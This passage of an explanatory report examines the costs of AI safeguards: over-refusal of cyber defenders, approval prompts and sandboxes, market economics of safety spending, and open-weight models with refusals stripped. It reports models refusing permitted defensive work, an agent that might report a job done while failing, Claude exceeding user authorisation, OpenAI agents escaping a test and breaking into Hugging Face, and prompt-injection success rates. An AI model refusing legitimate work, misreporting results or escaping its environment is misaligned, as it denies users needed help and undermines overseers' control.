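People who defend computer networks have to study attackers' tools, and their questions often sound like an attacker's. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse to help them. The study used 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from defenders, so every refusal was a mistake.

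The researchers work at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluates models. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024. They used a simple program to search the answers for phrases typical of refusals, policy references and warnings about misuse.

Overall, the models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The rate varied even more by task:

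| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system harder to break into) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis (searching a system's records) | 0% |

Vocabulary explains some of the refusals, but it can't explain most of them. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of the others. These two rates and the 12.2% average imply that only about 5% of requests contained any of the words, and that those requests account for roughly 38 of the 291 refusals.

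In a further analysis that supports this, Campbell and colleagues trained software to predict which requests the models would refuse. Its predictions were little better than chance when based only on whether a request contained attack words or a claim of authorisation. They were much better when the software used embeddings, which are numerical representations of a whole text's meaning. The models therefore seem to react to how closely a request's overall meaning resembles an attack, so a defender can't fix the problem by swapping a word or two.

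Models refused more often when users explained their situation. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or claimed some other authorisation, compared with 11.6% of requests that didn't. When the researchers rewrote the requests without those claims, the rate fell to 13.7%, though some of that drop might have come from asking again, because a model's answers vary between attempts. The researchers suggest that attackers pretend to have permission so often that models have learned to treat the claim as a warning sign.

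Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, adds that models seemed somewhat more likely to help when defenders described damage already under way. The effect disappeared if the request included either a word associated with attacks or a claim of authorisation.

The 43.8% figure for system hardening is probably too high. Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand and counted 35% as refusals, while the program had counted 50%. The paper concludes that its rates are upper bounds, but this doesn't follow for the overall average. The program counted only 12.2% of all answers as refusals, so the checked sample, which the paper calls random, must have contained an unusually large share of suspected refusals.

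The paper also reports that the program and the researchers agreed on 80% of the sample. That implies 35 false alarms among the 100 answers the program flagged, and 5 missed refusals among the 100 it didn't. Suppose those error rates held for the whole study:

- The true overall rate would be 12.2% × 0.65 + 87.8% × 0.05, or about 12%. The missed refusals would make up for the false alarms.
- The true rate for system hardening would be 43.8% × 0.65 + 56.2% × 0.05, or about 31%.

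So the average is probably accurate, and the contrast between tasks is smaller than reported, though still large. The results can't be carried over to current models, which may refuse more or less. Vals AI's tests suggest that the problem persisted in 2026, although in that case Anthropic had deliberately chosen a broad block.

A student who meets a refusal can rephrase the question and loses perhaps a minute. An AI agent responding to a break-in on its own may not be able to do that. Campbell and colleagues warn that it could fail silently, leaving the system exposed while reporting the job as done. Attackers can avoid refusals by choosing a model without safeguards. Some defenders also turn to open-weight models, as Hugging Face's investigators did, but company rules may prevent others from doing so.

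### Proving that the work is legitimate

If honest users can't prove who they are in a prompt, a developer can verify their identity outside the conversation and then loosen the safeguards for that customer. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for defensive security work and a Life Sciences Verification Program for organisations doing biological research. Mythos 5 went first to the partners in Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies access to Anthropic's strongest models for defending important software.

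These programmes restore some of what the safeguards block, but applicants have to wait. At Fable 5's launch in June, Anthropic wrote that some biomedical researchers and companies would be able to join a trusted-access programme "in the coming weeks". Two months later, it still described a scalable route for researchers as something it was committed to developing. Its help pages for Fable 5 and Opus 5 don't give a typical processing time for applications.

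When Anthropic wrote its help page, Opus 5.5 was not available in the cyber programme, so a verified defender who wanted fewer restrictions had to use the older Opus 5. The life sciences programme is for organisations' internal research and development, which seems to exclude students and independent researchers working alone. A small laboratory also does the same work to apply as a large drug company, but for a handful of scientists rather than hundreds.

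Some users also give up privacy. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar capability for 30 days, even when customers use them through another company's cloud service. It says that it won't train models on this data, that it logs every time a person looks at it, and that it almost always deletes it after the 30 days. It keeps the data to catch attacks that are visible only across many requests, and to find false positives.

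This rule applies to every user of those models, verified or not, and it matters most to those with confidential data. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations of Fable 5 because Anthropic would have retained its private test questions. A company with strict confidentiality duties could face the same problem. It can use Opus 5 with zero data retention, but then it gives up the stronger model.

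### Agents that stop and ask

A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex edits files and runs commands on the user's behalf. A mistaken command can delete a database. A web page or file may also contain planted instructions that hijack the agent, which is called prompt injection. The simplest protection is an approval prompt, which shows the user the proposed action and waits for a yes.

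A sandbox reduces how often an agent must ask the user for permission by limiting what the agent can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox in which the operating system lets the agent change files only in its working folder and connect only to approved servers. Both limits are needed because an agent with free access to the network could send out the user's secret keys, and one with free access to files could escape the sandbox and then reach the network. The agent asks for permission only when it needs to go beyond these limits.

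With automated blocking, another AI system decides which actions to allow. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, ordinary approval prompts return. OpenAI's equivalent is Auto-review, in which a separate agent decides whether Codex may act outside its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that Codex users previously had to choose between frequent approvals and a Full Access mode with less oversight.

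Claude Code users approve almost every permission prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the share at 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put it at 97%. Most commands are harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely than individual commands.

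Many users have stopped answering permission prompts. In Anthropic's figures from August 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. About 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer directly.

Sandboxes remove many interruptions, though companies measure interruptions differently. Anthropic found that its sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% when its own staff used it. Haugland (2026), in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, reports that sandboxed agents in Cursor, a code editor, stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The different measures may explain more of this gap than the sandboxes do, since an agent can stop for reasons other than a permission prompt. OpenAI reports that sessions using Auto-review stop for human approval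 roughly 200 times less often than sessions in manual mode. All these figures come from companies describing their own features.

### What approvals cost in human time

None of the companies has published the number of hours that users spend on approvals, but a rough calculation is possible. Anthropic describes developers as making "dozens or hundreds" of these decisions a day. Take a hypothetical developer who gets 100 prompts a day, five days a week, and apply each company's reported reduction to that same starting point:

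| Setting | Prompts a week | Time at 10 seconds each | Time at 1 minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every prompt by hand | 500 | 83 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Sandbox, 40% fewer | 300 | 50 minutes | 5 hours |
| Sandbox, 84% fewer | 80 | 13 minutes | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| Automated review, 200 times fewer | 2.5 | 25 seconds | 2.5 minutes |

Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic. Quick approvals would take about 7% of that time and careful ones about 42%. Few people would keep spending 42% of their time on approvals, so it's easy to see why they approve without checking carefully.

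The table leaves out the time the agent spends waiting. If the developer misses five prompts a week and returns to each after half an hour, the agent sits idle for another two and a half hours. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, people who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. But people who choose auto mode may already have been more productive or keener on agents, so the prompts may account for only part of the difference.

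Quick approvals also give users little protection. For a study of auto mode, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. People also got worse with repetition, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

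The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people at work, and Anthropic was arguing for its new default. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% fits what users and developers call approval fatigue. Users lose the time shown in the table even when it prevents almost nothing.

### Turning the restrictions off

A biologist can't switch off Fable 5's classifiers, because they exist to protect other people from what she might do. Approval prompts mostly protect the user's own files and accounts, and companies let users decide whether to keep the prompts. In Claude Code, users can change the permission mode with a keyboard shortcut. In Codex, they can choose Full Access or set the approval policy to "never", in which case the reviewing agent has nothing to review, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* points out.

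How much protection users give up by letting an agent skip permission checks depends on the product. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, tried 720 prompt-injection attacks on each of several combinations of model and setting. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded in Full Access mode and 5.83% with Auto-review. With Anthropic's latest models in Claude Code, an average of 0.09% succeeded when the agent skipped permissions, and none succeeded in auto mode.

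In this test, turning off the checks removed far more protection for Codex users than for Claude Code users. But Anthropic paid for the comparison, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards. The testers also left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser extensions, so the rates don't describe the full products.

Agents can do damage without any attacker. Inside Anthropic, auto mode stopped Claude from killing processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and deleting training jobs in progress on hundreds of chips. A user who skips permissions would have had no such check. In an earlier test, though, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

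For most users, though, auto mode is much less of a burden than answering prompts. In a test on 10,000 actions from Anthropic's staff, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, and the agent usually needs only one retry after a mistaken block. The classifier also uses some extra computing power. Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for this in August 2026, which moved a small part of the tax from those users to Anthropic.

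Sometimes the employer makes the choice instead of the user. An administrator can set one permission mode for a whole company or disable auto mode entirely, and employees then bear the resulting interruptions or risk. Customers whose data the agent can reach have no say in either case.

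## Who ends up paying once costs are passed on?

How much of a safeguard's cost a developer can pass on to its customers depends largely on whether its competitors have the same cost.

### A market with two firms

Suppose two firms sell similar AI services to 1,200 users, and every user buys from one of them. In a standard model of competition by the economist Harold Hotelling, differences in taste are positions on a line of length 1, with firm 1 at one end, firm 2 at the other, and the users spaced evenly between them. A user at distance x from firm 1 can buy from it at price p₁ and bear an inconvenience of t × x, or buy from firm 2 at price p₂ and bear an inconvenience of t × (1 − x).

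The number t is the switching cost. If t = 10, a user right next to firm 1 will choose firm 2 only if its price is at least 10 lower.

Firm 1's share of the users is 1/2 + (p₂ − p₁)/2t, the point on the line where a user is indifferent between the two. Each firm chooses its most profitable price given what the other charges, which for firm 1 is p₁ = (t + c₁ + p₂)/2, where c₁ is its cost of serving one user. Combining this with the matching equation for firm 2 gives:

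$$p_1 = t + \frac{2c_1 + c_2}{3} \qquad p_2 = t + \frac{c_1 + 2c_2}{3}$$

Both firms start with a cost of 50 per user, so both charge 60. A safeguard then adds 5 to a firm's cost per user. The table gives firm 1's figure first in each cell.

| | No safeguard | Both firms pay | Only firm 1 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per user | 50 and 50 | 55 and 55 | 55 and 50 |
| Price | 60 and 60 | 65 and 65 | 63.33 and 61.67 |
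| Users | 600 and 600 | 600 and 600 | 500 and 700 |
| Profit | 6,000 and 6,000 | 6,000 and 6,000 | 4,167 and 8,167 |

When both firms pay, users bear the whole cost. Both prices rise by 5, nobody has a reason to switch, and profits stay the same.

When firm 1 pays alone, it raises its price by only 3.33, because a larger rise would drive away too many users. Its share still falls from 50% to 41.7%. It spends 2,500 on the safeguard and recovers 1,667 of that through the higher price, but it also loses 100 users who each brought in a profit of 10. Its profit therefore falls by 1,833, or about 31%.

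Firm 2's profit rises by about 36% without it doing anything. It gains the 100 users, and it can charge 1.67 more because its competitor has become more expensive. Users also lose, together paying 2,833 more than before, and 1,167 of that goes to Firm 2, which has no safeguard.

So users bear a cost that both firms share, but a firm that takes on a cost alone bears most of it itself. Firm 1 loses profit equal to 73% of what it spends on the safeguard. If users could switch more easily (t = 5), as many AI customers can, Firm 1 would do even worse, and its profit would fall by 56%.

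These results depend on strong assumptions. In the example, users don't care whether a firm has a safeguard, the safeguard doesn't make the product worse, and every user has to buy from one of the two firms.

The safety cost also grows with the number of users, as a classifier's computing bill does. A fixed cost, such as a red-teaming programme, does not appear in the price formulas. If each firm had to spend 1,000 on one, both prices would stay at 60 and both profits would fall to 5,000. The firms would bear that cost themselves even though both faced it, at least until one left the market and the other could charge more.

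### When users can leave for something cheaper

Now suppose users can also choose a product whose supplier pays no alignment tax, such as an open-weight model without safeguards. Using it costs each user the equivalent of 67 in money and trouble.

While both firms charge 60, this makes no difference. Even the user halfway between them, who has an inconvenience of 5, faces a total of 65, which is better than 67. But if both firms added the safeguard and raised their prices to 65, that user would face a total of 70 and leave.

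The firms do best by charging 62, which is just low enough to keep the user in the middle. Users then bear 2 of the 5 and the firms bear 3. Each firm's profit falls by 30%, to 4,200. Nobody leaves, so market shares would not show that the alternative had moved most of the burden onto the firms.

If the safety cost were 10 instead of 5, keeping every user would no longer be worthwhile for the firms. Each firm would charge 63.50, and 360 of the 1,200 users would move to the product without safeguards.

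### Evidence from other industries

Studies of ordinary products support the distinction between shared and lone costs, although their estimates vary a lot. RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review for the UK's Office of Fair Trading, concludes that a firm typically passes on less of a cost that it alone faces than of one that affects the whole industry. It found some empirical support for this, but no clear evidence on how large the difference is.

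One of the clearest estimates of how much of a cost change firms pass on comes from a dispute over a merger between two American office-supply chains, Staples and Office Depot. *Identifying the Firm-Specific Cost Pass-Through Rate* (Ashenfelter, Ashmore and colleagues, 1998) compared Staples' prices with both chains' costs to separate cost changes that affected only Staples from those that affected both. When costs fell by 1% at Staples alone, it cut its prices by only 0.15% on average.

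In the two-firm example, a 10% rise in firm 1's cost raises its price by 5.6%, or 0.56% for each 1%. If AI developers behaved like Staples, a developer that was alone in paying for a safeguard would recover much less of the cost than firm 1 does. By contrast, excise taxes fall on a whole industry, and most of the studies of them that Ashenfelter and colleagues cite found that firms passed on slightly more than 100% of the tax.

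Staples is a retailer, not an AI developer, and Ashenfelter had presented the results in court for the US government, which opposed the merger. No one seems to have published an estimate for an AI safeguard.

Such an estimate would be hard to make because AI products change quickly. *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a May 2026 paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that the price of using a model has stayed fairly steady while quality has risen dramatically. A developer could therefore pass on a cost by holding back a price cut or tightening usage limits, without raising any customer's bill.

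### Firms that build on someone else's model

Many people use an AI model through another company's product, such as a travel agency's chatbot. RBB Economics explains that pass-through rates multiply along this kind of chain. If the model's provider passes two-thirds of a cost on to the agency, and the agency passes two-thirds of that on to travellers, the travellers bear about 44% of the original cost.

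But the agency can also do some of the safety work itself. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a single provider that sells access to several competing client firms. The companies act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each client bargains separately with the provider over its access fee.
3. Each client decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
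4. The clients compete by choosing how much to produce.

Only the clients bear the cost of accidents. If a travel agency's chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency may lose its reputation or pay a fine, while the provider loses nothing directly. The provider still has a reason to invest in safety, because clients will pay higher fees for a safer model.

Tsoy measures investment by the number of examples a company collects for safety training. Each client follows this rule:

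$$k^* = \max(0,\; k_m - n^{\rho})$$

- k* is the number of examples the client adds.
- n is the number of examples the provider has collected, counting the safety of the untreated model as one.
- ρ (rho) is a number between 0 and 1 for how well the provider's examples suit the client's work. If ρ is 0.5, then 2,500 of the provider's examples are worth √2,500 = 50 of the client's.
- k_m is the total the client wants, no matter who supplies it.

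The client wants more examples until another one would cost as much as it saves. That happens at:

$$k_m = \left(\frac{\beta b A}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

Here b is the part of the accident cost that training can remove, and β is how quickly that part shrinks as training increases. A is how much the client's profit falls when its costs rise, and λ is the price of one example. If β and λ are both 1 and b × A is 10,000, then k_m is √10,000 = 100.

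Under this rule, the provider's safety work replaces the clients' work. When the provider supplies the equivalent of 50 examples, each client adds 50, and when it supplies 60, each client adds 40. The total stays at 100 until the provider supplies more than 100. Up to that point, extra spending by the provider changes who pays for safety without making the product safer.

### Why the provider may invest too little

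The provider's work helps every client at once, so it can be much cheaper than having each client do its own. But the provider pays the full cost and receives only part of the benefit through its fees, which it negotiates after it has already spent the money.

Take ten clients who each want a total of 100 examples, and let ρ be 0.5 as before. An example costs a client 1 and the provider 0.05. Each client pays a flat fee that gives the provider half of whatever the client gains from the model. (All these numbers are invented.) Under Tsoy's formulas, the provider collects 2,500 examples, while 10,000 would maximise the industry's total profit:

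- With 2,500 examples, the provider spends 125 and the ten clients spend 50 each, for a total of 625.
- With 10,000 examples, the provider spends 500 and the clients spend nothing.

The clients would save 500 if the provider moved from the first arrangement to the second. The provider would spend 375 more, but its fees would rise by only 250, half of the clients' saving. It would lose 125, so it stops at 2,500.

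Together the clients could afford to make up the difference, but each bargains separately and has no reason to pay for work that also benefits its competitors. The underinvestment in this example wastes money but doesn't reduce safety, because the clients add the missing examples themselves. Tsoy finds that the provider always underinvests while clients are still adding their own examples. Once the provider supplies enough that they add none, it may invest too little or too much. It invests more when it charges a flat subscription than when it charges by the amount of text processed.

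### Why clients may invest more than suits their industry

Clients can have the opposite problem. When one travel agency makes its chatbot safer, it lowers its own costs and takes some business from other agencies. The agency counts that business as a gain, but it is only a transfer within the industry.

The size of this effect depends on how similar the clients' products are. Tsoy measures this similarity with a number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, where a higher value means closer substitutes. With ten clients, γ at 0.5 and β at 1, each client wants twice as much safety training as would maximise the industry's joint profit, which in the running example is 100 instead of 50.

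Still, 100 may not be too much for everyone else, because joint profit leaves out customers. Tsoy's broader measure includes what customers gain from the products but leaves out the harm that accidents do to them. When Tsoy adds this harm in an appendix, the best level of investment usually rises. It can also fall, because safer AI lowers costs, so firms produce more, and more output brings more of the accidents that training cannot prevent.

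More competition does not always increase safety either. Adding clients reduces each client's profit, which reduces how much training each one wants. Clients in a crowded market may therefore invest more than is best for their industry but less than they would with fewer competitors.

### What regulation does in this model

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard never reduces total safety, unlike in an earlier model where weak regulation backfires. But the standard doesn't necessarily increase total safety either, and its effect depends partly on whom it binds.

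Suppose a regulator requires the provider to collect at least 10,000 examples. In the running example, this corrects the provider's underinvestment and saves the industry 125, but the product is no safer than before because the clients stop adding their own 50 examples each. To raise the total to 120, the regulator would have to require 14,400 examples.

The regulator could instead require each client's finished product to reach 120. The clients would then do the extra work. Each would spend another 20 and save about 17 in accident costs, so its gain from using the model would fall by about 3. Since the access fee depends on that gain, the provider would bear half of that loss through a lower fee.

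Subsidies and higher fines for accidents also increase safety investment, though someone has to fund the subsidies. When β is 1, quadrupling the avoidable cost of accidents doubles the training that clients want. But strict rules of any kind reduce profits, and if they are strict enough, clients may stop using the model or the provider may leave the market.

Tsoy's result on liability is that if a law moves part of the existing liability for accidents from clients to the provider, the provider raises its fees by enough to cover it. Clients therefore still bear the cost, and investment and profits do not change.

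A law that creates new liability, instead of dividing existing liability, can increase safety. But it also makes the whole business less profitable, which discourages investment in safety.

The model is purely theoretical, and its assumption of perfect enforcement favours regulation. In the model, clients are all alike, access to AI doesn't let any of them drive the others out of the market, and more safety training never makes the AI less useful. An open-weight alternative reduces the provider's fees but not its investment, as long as clients stay with the provider.

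Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. This exclusion matters because the incentive to invest comes entirely from accidents that harm the client. A travel agency suffers when its chatbot insults a customer. But if someone used the same model to help make a biological weapon, the agency would bear almost none of the harm, so it would have little reason to pay its provider to prevent such misuse.

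### When the cost falls on someone outside the market

Suppose that in the earlier case of the two firms, each user without a safeguard causes an average of 8 in harm to strangers, for example through fraud. The safeguard costs 5 and prevents all of this harm.

If neither firm pays for the safeguard, the victims lose 9,600. Protecting them would have cost 6,000, so people as a whole would be 3,600 better off with the safeguard. (If it prevented only 2 of harm per user, they would be 3,600 worse off.) But a firm that adopted it alone would lose 31% of its profit. If firm 1 did so anyway, firm 2's 700 users would cause 5,600 in harm, including 800 from the 100 users who had left firm 1.

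Economists call such an externality a market failure. Tsoy's clients can offer their provider more money for a safer model, but a fraud victim can't make that bargain. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sexual images made of a person without their consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that is not part of the cost of developing the product. The report adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread over many people, appears late or is hard to trace to its source.

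Liability can in principle make the firm bear the cost. If firm 1 had to compensate every victim in full, going without the safeguard would cost it 8 per user, so it would rather pay 5 for the safeguard. But if victims could prove their case only half the time, the firm would expect to pay only 4 per user in compensation and would save money by leaving the safeguard out.

People harmed by AI may have little chance of proving a case. Bengio and colleagues point out that outsiders often can't connect a harm to a particular design choice, partly because companies don't publish everything about how they manage risk. Responsibility may also be divided among the model's developer, the firm that built the application, the business that deployed it and the person who used it.

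### When buyers want safety and pay for it

The result changes if the same harm of 8 falls on users, for instance because an agent without a safeguard might delete their files or leak their data. If users know about this harm, they will pay up to 8 more for the safer product.

Suppose firm 1 again adopts the safeguard alone. Firm 1 now charges 66 and attracts 660 of the 1,200 users, while firm 2 charges 59. Firm 1's profit rises by 21%, to 7,260, and firm 2's falls to 4,860. Firm 2 can get back to 6,000 by adopting the safeguard too, so both firms adopt it, and each user pays 5 more to avoid a loss of 8.

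How often real buyers behave like this depends on who they are. CNAS compares how much of the possible harm the customer would bear in four uses of AI.

CNAS considers businesses the most promising paying customers in its comparison, partly because many in the industry expect them to bring in the most revenue. Established companies tend to be cautious, have regulations to follow, and employ IT and security staff who can watch for strange behaviour. A power company could lose its reputation and face lawsuits if an AI system disrupted its service. CNAS thinks demand from such customers could start a "race to the top", in which developers compete to show that their models are reliable.

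However, businesses may struggle to tell which products are safe. Developers publish model cards, documents that describe a new model and its tests, but these have no standard format and mainly suit technical readers. A company comparing two applications can't easily use them to judge the risk for its own use. It may buy a riskier product than it wanted, or buy nothing. Some large insurers have also begun to exclude AI from their general liability policies because they can't quantify the risk, which gives cautious companies another reason to wait.

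Even a well-informed business has little reason to pay for protection against harm to strangers. It will pay for an agent that stays within its authority, but it gains almost nothing from a classifier that stops another customer from making a weapon. A business that does biological research may find the classifier a nuisance. CNAS expects business demand to help national security somewhat, but imperfectly.

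Governments have more reason than any other customer to care about catastrophic harm, because they would have to deal with the consequences. They are also likely to be stricter than businesses about unpredictable systems, especially in military work, and they buy enough to turn their requirements into industry standards. But a government may also want fewer safeguards, and may press a developer to relax restrictions on military or police uses. CNAS describes Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon as being about such restrictions.

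Among paying customers, consumers probably have the weakest demand for safety. Someone may worry that criminals will steal their personal data but care much less whether a product they use adds to cybersecurity risks for everyone. Consumers also know far less about the product than its developer does, and judging by past online services, few of them study the terms they accept.

Many consumer products are free and earn money from advertising, so the developer has no price to raise when safety adds to its costs. It has to show more ads, tighten usage limits, or absorb the cost. Because its revenue depends on how many people use the product and for how long, it also has a reason to avoid safeguards that send people elsewhere.

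Finally, a company may keep a powerful model for internal use, for example to write the code for its next model or to choose investments. No outside customer would then demand safety or share its cost. The company may decide it needs fewer safeguards because it never plans to release the model, but the model could still leak. CNAS imagines a biotech firm that automates its research in secret and accidentally creates a dangerous pathogen. Internal use limits misuse in one respect, because only a small group of approved people can access the model.

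## How do open-weight models let people avoid the tax?

In the example of the two firms, users could switch to a product without safeguards at a cost of 67 each in money and trouble. Open-weight models are the closest real equivalent to that product. Most of the developer's safeguards are not included in the download, and the user can change the rest.

### Which safeguards travel with the weights

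A company that runs a model on its own servers can train it to refuse, screen requests with classifiers, watch for patterns of misuse, ban accounts and fix weaknesses that turn up later. Most of these need control over who uses the model, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models.)

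| Safeguard | What the developer needs for it | What happens when someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Only the weights | It travels with them |
| Classifiers | Control of the machine the model runs on | They stay behind, though the new operator can add its own |
| Monitoring | A view of the conversations | It stops |
| Account bans | Accounts | There are none to ban |
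| Later fixes | The power to replace the model | They reach only people who choose to download the new version |

Whoever holds the weights can remove the refusal training cheaply.

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic discovered people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic, which hosts Claude, banned and reported the accounts, then used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. If those people had run a downloaded model on their own computers, its developer could not have seen their conversations.

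Even when the developer of an open-weight model learns of a weakness, it cannot fix the copies that people have already downloaded. Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, got the open-weight model Kimi 2.6 to produce instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. It told the developer, Moonshot AI, and had heard nothing back when CBS News reported the story. Any fix would have reached only people who downloaded the model afterwards.

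Developers who release their weights also avoid some costs, since they don't have to run classifiers on other people's machines. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Help Net Security, 2026) summarises a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that organisations running these models may have to supply the missing controls themselves. A firm that does so takes over part of the alignment tax from the developer. If the firm adds no controls, it avoids that part of the tax, and its customers and outsiders bear the risk.

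### How many modified models are there?

In May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models whose refusals had been removed with one common technique, up from about 600 in 2024. These figures from the American broadcaster NPR appeared in WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

The Financial Times investigated the same subject that month with Alice, an AI security firm, and The Irish Times also published the findings as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Modified versions of Meta's and Google's open models answered questions about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. The maker of one tool for removing guardrails told the Financial Times that people had used it to create more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times.

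The toolmaker counted the 13 million downloads himself, and he has an interest in his tool looking popular. The average is about 3,700 downloads per model, but a few popular models probably account for most of the total.

Later counts don't show a clear trend because each used a different search. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 listings for July under three different labels. CBS News found more than 8,000 under a single search phrase. Several listings can also be the same model, since people often upload versions compressed for different machines.

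Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use these models. One person may download ten versions and keep none, and an automated system may download the same file every time it restarts. The counts can also be too low, because one download can serve a whole company or criminal group, and people can share copies privately.

We can infer even less about harm from the counts. The models run on users' own computers without an internet connection, so nobody else can see what they ask. A harmful answer adds to the danger only if the user couldn't have found the same information elsewhere and is able to act on it. The number of crimes that modified models made possible would be a better measure, but no one appears to have estimated it.

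### People who want harmful help

The evidence that people use modified models for harm is mostly anecdotal. NPR's examples include a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted help with scam calls was referred to a tool for removing a model's safeguards. Neither example shows that an attack or a fraud followed.

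The evidence that criminals use open-weight models in general is stronger. The security company CrowdStrike found that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (2026). Another firm, Dream, found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, as reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). These findings show that hackers chose open models, but not that the attacks would have failed without them.

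Hackers may not need a modified model. When AISI tested recent open-weight models on hacking tasks, safeguards barely interfered, and DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only occasionally. Counting modified models therefore misses attackers who use unmodified open models.

### Defenders whom closed models refused

Many people turn to open models for legitimate work. The best-documented case is Hugging Face, which did so after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026.

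The investigators had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. They wanted AI agents to reconstruct the order of events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says they first sent the material to leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. A later report from the company identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", according to Fortune (2026).

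The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The stolen credentials in the log also never left the team's systems, which would have been an advantage even if the closed models had done the analysis.

Hugging Face avoided the performance tax by choosing a different model, GLM-5.2, and did not describe removing any safeguards from it. A count of modified models would therefore not include this case.

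The case is weaker evidence about attackers. Hugging Face wrote at the time that it didn't know whether the attacker had used a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open one. The attacking agents turned out to be running on OpenAI's closed models and had escaped from a test. An open model helped investigate the attack, but the case doesn't show whether criminals gain more from open weights than defenders do.

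Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but added that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Its co-founder Clément Delangue, whose company's business is hosting open models, went further and wrote that all defenders need more powerful models "without restrictions, especially open ones" (quoted in CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, 2026). OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme only after the attack, when access was less useful.

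Individual security researchers told similar stories that month in Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026). Chris Thompson, who runs the security firm RemoteThreat, complained of inconsistent answers and limits that changed almost daily, even in the programmes for approved users. He said this pushed serious researchers towards models such as GLM that they could run themselves. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, said defenders ask for things that look like attacks because getting an AI to exploit a bug can be the way to confirm that it is real and worth fixing.

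Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of CrowdFense, found the approval programmes infantilising, but his team still used the leading closed models for reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions). He feared that a valuable flaw might leak through the cloud or end up in training data, so the team searched for new vulnerabilities on local models, and would have done so even if the closed models had refused less.

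These are the views of a handful of people and don't show how many researchers have switched. Supporters of open models have also circulated stronger claims. One developer claimed the open model Kimi K3 fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on, but SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that this was one user's account, not a known benchmark.

### Do safeguards drive ordinary customers away?

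In an early case, fewer people adopted DALL·E 2 than its less restricted competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. Leike cautioned in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that this is only a correlation, because the products also differed in other ways.

Stable Diffusion and Midjourney both attracted more users than DALL·E 2, but only Stable Diffusion had downloadable weights. Midjourney ran on its maker's servers, so open weights can't fully explain why both were more popular. Looser limits might, but so might price, ease of access or the look of the pictures.

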